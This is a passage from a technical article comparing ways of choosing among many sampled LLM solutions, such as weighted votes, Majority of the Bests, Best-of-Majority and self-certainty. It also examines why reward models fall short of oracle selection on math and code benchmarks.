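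The weighted vote also beat best-of-N with their process reward model on Qwen's solutions. It was ahead in all five runs and averaged 68.6%, compared with 65.2% for best-of-N.

### Using pooled scores to guide new samples

CRISP, the method that Li and colleagues propose, pools scores in the same way and then uses the result to generate more solutions. With a chat reward model, it works as follows:

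1. The generator writes 16 solutions. If they all reach the same answer, CRISP returns it.
2. Otherwise, CRISP normalises the scores and sums them for each final answer.
3. It takes the highest-scoring solution to the leading answer and keeps its first few steps.
4. The generator writes eight more solutions that continue from those steps, and CRISP recalculates the sums. It runs at most three rounds of generation, counting the first.

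With Skywork-Reward and Qwen2.5-3B, CRISP solved 70% of MATH-500 and 91% of GSM8K, compared with 64% and 83% for the vote. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, it solved 49%, fewer than the weighted vote did. A poor reward model does more harm here because its scores also determine which partial solutions the generator continues.

Most of CRISP's advantage seems to come from this guidance. In a test with the chat reward model, removing the pooling lowered accuracy from 73% to 71%, which could easily be chance. Replacing the continuation of whole solutions with a step-by-step search lowered accuracy to 64%. CRISP's results are therefore weak evidence about how to choose from a fixed set of samples.

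### Counting the winners of many small contests

Majority of the Bests treats the result of best-of-N as partly random. For Qwen2.5-3B and ArmoRM, Rakhsha and colleagues estimated how often best-of-64 would succeed on each of 500 MMLU-Pro math questions when repeated with fresh samples. The success rate was between 10% and 90% on about 175 of them. If best-of-N selects the correct answer in 40% of runs and no other answer in more than 20%, a single run usually fails, but a majority vote over the answers selected in many runs succeeds.

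Running many separate contests would take too many samples, so the method reuses the same ones. From $N$ samples it draws subsets of $m$ with replacement, so one sample can appear in many subsets. No simulation is necessary. If $k$ is a sample's position when sorted from lowest to highest score, its chance of winning a subset is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^m-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^m$$

Adding these chances for each answer gives the last column of the ten-sample table. Majority of the Bests is therefore a weighted vote in which a sample's weight depends only on its rank. With 128 samples and subsets of 11, the top sample has 8% of the total weight and the top eight have about half. Cobbe and colleagues used a simpler version of this idea, taking a vote among their verifier's highest-scoring solutions.

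The method's answer depends on the subset size, $m$. If $m$ equals $N$, the top-scoring sample appears in about 63% of subsets and wins each of those, so the method gives the same answer as best-of-N. If $m$ is 1, the method is a plain vote. Rakhsha and colleagues recommend setting $m$ to the square root of $N$ or choosing it with an automatic rule. The rule tries a series of sizes, each three-quarters of the one before, and keeps the size at which the answers' shares of wins change least. In their tests, both choices did nearly as well as the best fixed size.

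Majority of the Bests can do better or worse than best-of-N, depending on how the wrong samples are split among answers. In the exponential example from the section on why gains stop, 10% of samples are correct and best-of-N stalls at 23%. Suppose the wrong samples split evenly among four answers, each with 22.5% of all samples. A plain vote fails, and so does a weighted vote, because correct solutions score only twice as high on average as wrong ones. But best-of-N selects each wrong answer just 19% of the time and the correct one 23% of the time, so Majority of the Bests succeeds if there are enough samples. With three wrong answers, best-of-N selects each 26% of the time. Majority of the Bests then always fails, while best-of-N still succeeds 23% of the time.

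The table gives Rakhsha and colleagues' results, in percent, on MATH-500 with 128 samples per problem. GRM is a general reward model with 3 billion parameters, and Majority of the Bests uses the automatic rule.

| Reward model | Generator | Best-of-N | Vote | Weighted vote | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 60.7 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| ArmoRM | Gemma-2-9B | 52.2 | 52.9 | 53.9 | 56.2 |
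| ArmoRM | Qwen2.5-3B | 60.6 | 66.4 | 67.1 | 68.5 |
| GRM | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7 | 60.7 | 63.6 | 64.3 |
| GRM | Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 52.9 | 56.2 | 57.5 |
| GRM | Qwen2.5-3B | 64.0 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.5 | 60.7 | 65.1 | 64.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Gemma-2-9B | 55.9 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 59.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Qwen2.5-3B | 63.4 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 69.7 |

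On average, Majority of the Bests beat plain voting by 3.6 points and best-of-N by 6.5, and the weighted vote beat plain voting by 2.6. Even where best-of-N did much worse than plain voting, as it did with all three reward models on Llama's solutions, the scores still contained information a vote could use. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the original Skywork-Reward did harm on solutions by the same generator, but since the scores were useful here, that failure doesn't apply to general reward models as a group.

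The reported standard errors are about one point. Their calculation counts four runs on each of 500 problems as 2,000 independent trials, so results on a new set of problems could differ by more than that.

Majority of the Bests beat best-of-N in 23 of 30 comparisons, which used the reward models ArmoRM and GRM on five benchmarks, including chemistry and commonsense questions. It tied two and lost five, with each loss under a point. In those five, best-of-N also beat plain majority voting.

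The weighted vote was less dependable. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it scored 36.4% with GRM and Llama-3.1-8B, against 75.8% for the plain vote and 78.1% for best-of-N. Negative scores are a likely cause. A hundred solutions that score −1 each add up to −100, so their answer loses to one with a single solution that scores −3. Majority of the Bests avoids this problem because it uses only ranks, and it scored 78.5%.

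Using only ranks also discards the size of the score differences, which can be informative. With Skywork-Reward-V2 and Llama on the MMLU-Pro math questions, the weighted vote reached 69.5% accuracy, while Majority of the Bests, which uses only ranks, reached 66.0%.

To find where their method loses, Rakhsha and colleagues also grouped MMLU-Pro math questions by how often Gemma-2-9B solved them and how well ArmoRM ranked the solutions. Using small subsets instead of all 128 samples hurt most on questions where ArmoRM ranked well but Gemma was seldom right, because a small subset often contains no correct solution. Counting winners helped most on questions where both models did fairly well.

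### Discarding rare answers first

Best-of-Majority removes every answer that makes up less than a minimum share, $\alpha$, of the samples. Di and colleagues show why this limits the harm from an unreliable reward model. If an answer makes up a share $\alpha$ of the samples and its score is off by $\Delta$, it adds $\alpha\Delta^2$ to the average squared error $\varepsilon^2$. A frequent answer therefore can't be badly overrated unless the average error is large.

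For a problem whose only correct answer has probability $p$, and with $\alpha$ set to $3p/4$, they prove a bound on how far the result falls short of a perfect choice:

$$\text{shortfall}\;\lesssim\;\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt p}+\frac{1}{p}\,e^{-pN/32}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the error in the correct answer's own score. This bound does not grow with $N$, whereas Huang and colleagues' worst case for best-of-N contains the term $\varepsilon\sqrt N$. But a user has to set $\alpha$ without knowing $p$. A threshold that is too high removes the correct answer, and one that is too low lets overrated answers through.

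The experiments show both risks. The table extends Di and colleagues' 500-sample comparison, which used a math-trained reward model, to stricter thresholds and AIME problems. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if any of ten submitted answers is correct.

| Minimum share | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 53.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.3% | 86.0 | 56.7 | 73.3 |
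| 0.5% | 86.8 | 53.3 | 70.0 |
| 1.5% | 87.4 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Majority vote | 86.4 | 36.7 | 60.0 |

The strictest threshold, 1.5%, scored highest on MATH-500, one point above the plain vote. It scored lowest of the four settings on AIME because it removed the correct answer on at least four of the 30 problems, as the ten-answer column shows. Every threshold still beat the vote by a wide margin on AIME, where the generator's most common answer was often wrong.

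Di and colleagues also varied the number of AIME samples from 100 to 2,000. With 200 or more, Best-of-Majority beat both simple methods, and its accuracy did not fall noticeably as samples were added. They report the same overall pattern with InternLM2's reward model, which has no special math training.

### Using the generator's own confidence

A combined method can also work without a reward model. Kang and colleagues score a solution by its self-certainty, which measures how far the generator's probabilities are from uniform:

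$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_{ij}\big)$$

The solution has $n$ tokens, the vocabulary has $V$, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the generator assigned to vocabulary token $j$ at position $i$. Self-certainty is zero if all tokens are equally likely, and it rises as the probability concentrates on a few of them. The generator computes these probabilities anyway, so the score takes almost no extra compute. Scores based only on the chosen tokens' probabilities tended to be higher for longer solutions and for ones that never reached an answer, while self-certainty did not show this bias.

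The table gives accuracy on MATH with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent.

| Method | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Highest self-certainty | 54.6 | 56.7 |
| Majority vote | 58.6 | 63.4 |
| Highest average per answer | 46.9 | 32.9 |
| Highest sum per answer | 59.1 | 63.5 |
| Rank-weighted vote | 58.9 | 64.1 |

Averaging the scores for each answer does worst, and it gets worse with more samples, probably because an answer that appears only once can have an extreme average. Best-of-Majority also averages scores, but its threshold removes most of these answers first.

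In the rank-weighted vote, the least confident of $N$ samples gets weight 1, the next $2^q$, and so on up to $N^q$. The table uses $q=1.2$. Majority of the Bests, with subsets of $m$ samples, has nearly the same form, with $q$ about $m-1$. The top sample counts a little over twice as much as the middle one when $q=1.2$, but about a thousand times as much in Majority of the Bests with subsets of 11. Steep weights worked well with the reward models, but raising $q$ to just 2 lowered the self-certainty vote to 60.0%, below the plain vote, apparently because confidence is too weak a signal for such steep weights.

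The best self-certainty vote gained only 0.7 points over plain voting, and Kang and colleagues chose its exponent by comparing results on the test problems. In a single trial with a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 0.4 points. These small gains are consistent with Althoubi's 2026 finding that confidence weighting did not significantly improve on voting.

### From answers to programs

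These methods apply directly to code tasks with a short final answer, such as CRUXEval, where the model predicts the output of a given Python program. With 64 samples, Kang and colleagues got 45.8% from self-certainty alone, 50.4% from a plain vote and 50.9% from the rank-weighted vote, which combines the two and was also slightly ahead on math.

For programming tasks, the selector can group programs that give the same outputs on the same inputs, then add up the scores in each group. CodeT is a weighted vote of this kind, with passed tests as the weights. The result depends on which inputs are run, because a wrong program that fails only on an untested input is grouped with the correct ones, and the selector may return it.

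Kang and colleagues also used self-certainty to pick single programs on LiveCodeBench, without grouping. Self-certainty beat a nearly deterministic attempt for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and improved with more samples. The experiments with CRISP, Majority of the Bests and Best-of-Majority included no program-writing tasks, so they don't show whether summing a chat reward model's scores within groups of programs would help. On hard contest problems, where perhaps one program in a hundred is correct, summing scores would probably work only if the wrong programs failed in many different ways.

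## How much of the gap is the reward model's fault?

In the 10,000-sample experiment by Brown and colleagues, coverage on MATH reached 98%, but selection reached only about 41%. This suggests that the reward model failed to select correct solutions because it can't distinguish them from wrong ones.

The gap could also have other causes. The oracle may count lucky guesses as solutions or rely on faulty tests. The reward model may respond to correctness, but more strongly to style. It may also score ordinary solutions accurately but fail on unusual ones, or on problems too hard for the language model it started from.

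### Lucky guesses

On math, the oracle usually checks only the final answer. If the generator guessed that answer, the solution contains no correct reasoning for a reward model to recognise. To see how often this happens, Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solutions to GSM8K problems, all with final answers that matched the benchmark's. They grouped the problems by how often the generator got them right.

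| Generator's success rate | Problems | Solutions read | Sound | Unsound | Benchmark's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 10 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 29 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 84 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The reasoning was sound in 96 of the 105 solutions, or 91%. Three of the nine unsound solutions are for a single problem for which GSM8K lists a wrong answer. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, so the oracle counts the problem as unsolved by that model.

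Lucky guesses should matter most on problems that the generator usually gets wrong. Excluding the faulty problem, 38 of the 42 solutions in the two hardest groups were sound. These solutions cover only 14 problems, but they make luck an unlikely explanation for most of the gap on GSM8K, where reaching the answer usually takes several steps of arithmetic.

Brown and colleagues did no such audit on MATH, where more of the correct answers could be lucky guesses. If a generator can't solve a problem and picks at random among 20 plausible answers, one of them correct, a hundred samples will include the correct answer 99% of the time. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses will include it 94% of the time, so coverage there is very weak evidence that the generator can solve the problem.

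Solvers can also reach a right answer through bad reasoning without guessing. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes several ways this happens, such as testing a few small values and declaring that a pattern always holds, or making two sign errors that cancel out. Minerva's developers estimated that its coverage of MATH would have been at most about a fifth lower without such solutions. The same drop would leave Llama's coverage at about 79%, still almost twice the 41% that selection reached. Llama's real drop may be larger, because 10,000 samples give it many more chances to reach a right answer by luck.

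Scoring the whole argument is a stricter test than checking only the final answer. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), experts scored proofs of competition problems from 0 to 7. Choosing among 16 proofs by the experts' scores gave an average of 4.62 points, while choosing with a simple right-or-wrong language-model judge gave 2.48. So a large gap can remain even when a lucky final answer earns nothing. The paper's own grader, which combines several scores from a strong reasoning model, reached 4.14, but it had a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem, which someone with an unsolved problem doesn't have.

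### Faulty tests

The hidden tests that serve as the oracle for code can pass wrong solutions and fail correct ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had flaky tests, which can pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. The benchmark's own fix occasionally failed some of these tests. Two of the issues involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a fix that doesn't sort its output passes only when the elements happen to come out in the expected order. Repeated sampling makes a lucky pass more likely, since 250 attempts at a bad fix that passes one run in twenty will almost certainly include a pass. But the overall results were similar without the affected problems, so flaky tests don't explain the rise from 15.9% to 56%.

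The CodeContests tests have the opposite fault and sometimes reject correct solutions. Of the 122 problems with listed Python solutions, 35 had at least one supposedly correct solution that failed the tests. In some cases the problem allows several outputs, but the tests accept only one. In others, a program generated test inputs by altering existing ones, and the resulting inputs broke the problem's rules, for example by giving zero where the statement promises a positive integer.

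Tests that accept only one of several valid outputs give the oracle an advantage that no reader of the code could match. Among thousands of correct programs, the oracle can find one that happens to print the expected output. A reward model cannot determine which valid output the tests expect, and it gets no credit for picking a correct program that prints a different one. Part of the gap on these problems therefore comes from the benchmark.

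Tests can also be too lenient. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) took programs that passed the original HumanEval and MBPP tests and ran them on the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Weaker generators had a larger share of these programs fail the larger tests. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor original tests. One task, for example, was to return the positive numbers in a list, and a program that also converted decimals to integers passed because the original tests contained only integers.

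If only 85% of a weak model's programs that pass the tests are correct, it cannot match a stronger model that is right 90% of the time on its first attempt, no matter how many attempts the weak model gets.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does damage. They gave a correct program a value of 1, a wrong program that passes the tests a value of $-C$, and no program at all a value of 0. If a passing program is correct with probability $q$, submitting it is worth

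$$q-C(1-q)$$

which is positive only if $q>C/(1+C)$. With $C=4$, at least 80% of passing programs have to be correct. Easy tasks usually produce a pass within a few attempts. Later passes come mostly from hard tasks, where $q$ is lower, so each further attempt is more likely to do harm. With $C=4$, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the experiment, even though extra samples cost nothing.

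An oracle that uses the same lenient tests to pick and to grade counts wrong programs as correct if they pass. A good reward model should therefore reject some of the programs behind a high HumanEval oracle score. But lenient tests can't explain why most chat reward models ranked programs so poorly in Frick and colleagues' experiment, which used MBPP-Plus, because that benchmark already includes the extra tests.

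### Style against correctness

Even if a reward model's scores reflect correctness, it could still pick badly if length or formatting affects them more. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates correctness from style. For each of 529 math problems and 228 coding problems, GPT-4o wrote one correct and one incorrect response. It then rewrote both in three styles: a short summary, detailed plain text, and detailed text with headings and other formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine pairs per problem.

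The table shows how often five reward models preferred the correct response. "Against" means the incorrect response was more detailed or more heavily formatted, and "with" means the correct response was. Guessing gives 50%.

| Reward model | Math, style against | Math, same style | Math, style with | Code, style against | Code, same style | Code, style with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 28.4 | 65.9 | 87.6 | 30.7 | 56.9 | 75.9 |
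| Nemotron-4-340B | 43.0 | 60.2 | 76.2 | 48.5 | 60.5 | 69.0 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 48.3 | 64.2 | 73.1 | 27.1 | 53.7 | 78.8 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 38.5 | 62.6 | 79.4 | 31.4 | 58.5 | 80.7 |
| InternLM2-7B | 67.0 | 71.6 | 75.5 | 22.8 | 50.0 | 76.3 |

A simple model helps to compare the two influences. Suppose that correctness raises a response's score by $d$ and the richer style raises it by $s$, both measured in units of the random variation in the difference between two scores. If that variation is normally distributed, the three accuracies are

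$$\Phi(d-s),\qquad \Phi(d),\qquad \Phi(d+s)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For Skywork-Reward on math, the "against" and "with" columns give $d\approx0.3$ and $s\approx0.9$, so style counted about three times as much as correctness. For InternLM2-7B on math, $d$ is about 0.57 and $s$ only 0.13. On code, the same reward model has a $d$ of almost exactly zero and an $s$ of 0.73.

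InternLM2-7B's results suggest that a reward model chooses by style when it can't judge the content, and that style has little effect otherwise. Asking for a separate correctness rating doesn't solve the problem. Nemotron-4-340B gives one, but Liu and colleagues found that its ratings for correct and incorrect responses overlapped heavily on math and code.

The "against" columns probably exaggerate the harm that style does in best-of-N. Samples from one generator tend to look alike, so the same-style columns are closer to the task of choosing among them. The short versions of the math solutions also averaged 319 tokens, compared with 720 for the formatted ones, and a summary that leaves out steps gives any reader less reason to trust the result.

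Other harmless changes can also cause a reward model to misrank answers. *reWordBench*, by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, altered inputs in ways that should leave the correct ranking unchanged, and leading reward models lost a lot of accuracy, sometimes falling well below chance.

### Removing the question, or changing it

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested what reward models respond to by changing their input. They removed the question, removed half of the solution, or paired the solution with a different problem's question, then repeated best-of-N selection with the new scores. The reward models were trained on math solutions, so the results apply only indirectly to chat reward models.

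The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over MATH-500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. The first two reward models picked from eight solutions generated by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and Skywork-o1-PRM picked from 16 generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| What the reward model received | Llama-based outcome model | Llama-based process model | Skywork-o1-PRM 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
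| Nothing (a single answer) | 24.8 | 24.8 | 64.4 |
| Question and full solution | 35.2 | 33.0 | 67.4 |
| Solution only | 32.2 | 31.1 | 67.2 |
| Question and second half | 32.2 | 30.8 | 66.4 |
| Question and first half | 32.6 | 29.7 | 65.5 |
| Wrong question and full solution | 24.0 | 23.2 | 64.5 |

With the question removed, the two Llama-based models kept about 70% to 75% of their gain over a single answer. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem.

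A good verifier could also produce these results. Solutions usually restate the numbers and the goal, so a reader can often find a mistake without seeing the question. When the eight solutions are paired with the wrong question, a good verifier should give them all a low score because none of them answers it. The choice among them then becomes random, and accuracy falls to about that of a single answer, as it did here.

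The outcome model kept three-quarters of its gain when it scored only the first half of each solution. This result is harder to interpret, because the scores may have reflected a sound approach or just a writing style that tends to accompany one.

Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the question with random ones, which changed the scores more than removing the question did, especially on GSM8K. A verifier's scores should change when the numbers do, but Xu and colleagues report only the size of the changes, so it isn't clear whether the scores went down.

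Adding a mistake to a solution tests more directly whether reward models detect mistakes. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o make controlled changes to math solutions, then scored them with two 7-billion-parameter process reward models, Skywork-o1-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Rewording a solution or making it wordier changed nearly all scores by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so these two models were barely sensitive to style, unlike the chat models in RM-Bench.

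Tiwari and colleagues found that the reward models detected some real faults reliably and missed others. When the question no longer matched the solution, Skywork's score typically dropped by about 0.8, while Qwen's hardly changed. Qwen's training may explain this, since it learned to find the first wrong step, and a sound solution to a different problem may have none. When GPT-4o inserted a false assumption into the reasoning, Qwen's score often fell by the full 1 point but in many other cases stayed almost the same. Skywork's score fell less overall.

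### Unfamiliar solutions and weak base models

Li and colleagues blame unfamiliar samples for the rare wrong answers that get the highest scores. They varied the sampling temperature and also the diversity of solutions in a tree search. In this search, the generator tries several continuations at each step and the reward model scores them. Accuracy was highest with about five continuations per step and fell with more. Shallow trees, with three or five levels, worked best.

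Like the temperature test, the tree search doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, because a wider or deeper search also uses the reward model for more decisions, giving its ordinary mistakes more chances to affect the result. Unfamiliarity is a plausible cause of failures at the very top of the score range, but it can't explain errors on typical samples. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both responses in an ordinary style, and the reward models still misjudged 28% to 40% of the same-style math pairs.

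There is better evidence that the base model matters. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) compared how well eight open Llama and Qwen models solved MATH problems with how well they picked out correct solutions on the RewardMATH benchmark. The correlation was 0.83, but with only eight models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.97. On code, *Themis* found that larger reward models judged correctness better than smaller ones in every model family it tested.

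Ma and colleagues compared the effects of a grader's ability and the information it is given. With only general instructions, o3's scores for a proof were off by 1.7 points on average, and GPT-4o's by 3.0. Both scored proofs too high on average, GPT-4o by 2.6 points. A grader that can't follow a proof well enough to find the flaw will tend to accept the proof. Giving GPT-4o a marking scheme for the problem reduced its average error to 1.8 points, about the same as o3's without one.

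When a reward model fails because its base model is weak, the failure is still the reward model's, but the remedy is different, since better labels may help little if the model can't follow the mathematics. Ability isn't the only factor, though. The 340-billion-parameter Nemotron did worse than much smaller reward models on same-style math pairs, perhaps because its preference labels carried little information about correctness.

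### Blind to correctness, or weakly sensitive to it?

If a reward model's scores had nothing to do with correctness, it would rank about half of all pairs correctly. Most chat reward models do clearly better than that on math, so their scores on those samples are related to correctness, but this doesn't prove that they check the mathematics. *RRM* (2024) points out that if 80% of preferred replies are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by scoring longer replies higher. RM-Bench's same-style pairs remove most of that shortcut, and accuracy on math still ranges from 60% to 72% in the table above. The remaining above-chance accuracy could come from checking the math or from subtler signs of a good solution.

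A reward model that is only weakly sensitive to correctness can seem unable to detect it at all when there are many candidates. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, built RewardMATH, the test of picking one correct solution out of ten, to be harder than a test on pairs. According to *AceMath*, most reward models score about 30% or less on it. Kim, Kang and colleagues report that many language models used as judges scored close to zero because they gave right and wrong solutions the same score.

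A score of 30% sounds like failure, but guessing would give 10%. Suppose all scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the correct solution's average is higher by $d$. Its chance of beating $n$ incorrect solutions is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^n\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. To succeed 30% of the time against nine incorrect solutions, a reward model needs $d\approx0.87$, which means ranking 73% of pairs correctly. Against 99 incorrect solutions, the same reward model would succeed only 7% of the time. ArmoRM's 20.5% on RewardMATH corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 65%, not far from the 71% that Frick and colleagues measured on their own MATH pairs. The low score is therefore consistent with a modest but real sensitivity to correctness.

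Losing to a majority vote doesn't show that a reward model can't tell right solutions from wrong ones, since the vote has the advantage on easy problems. If six of ten samples are right, the vote always picks the right answer, while a reward model with 73% pairwise accuracy does so a little under 90% of the time. If four are right and the other six share one wrong answer, the vote always picks the wrong one, while the reward model picks the right one about 75% of the time. These figures assume that the samples' scores are independent.

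A loss to majority voting shows that the reward model's top pick is less reliable than the most common answer among the samples. The scores can still add information, as they did in all nine of Rakhsha and colleagues' pairings on MATH-500. Scores unrelated to correctness would be very unlikely to help in all nine.

For math, the evidence suggests that chat reward models can detect correctness, but only weakly. Starling-RM-34B's worse-than-random picks show that a reward model can still fail completely with a particular generator. For code, several of the 2024 chat reward models can barely tell correct programs from incorrect ones. With style held constant, InternLM2-7B preferred the correct program exactly half the time.
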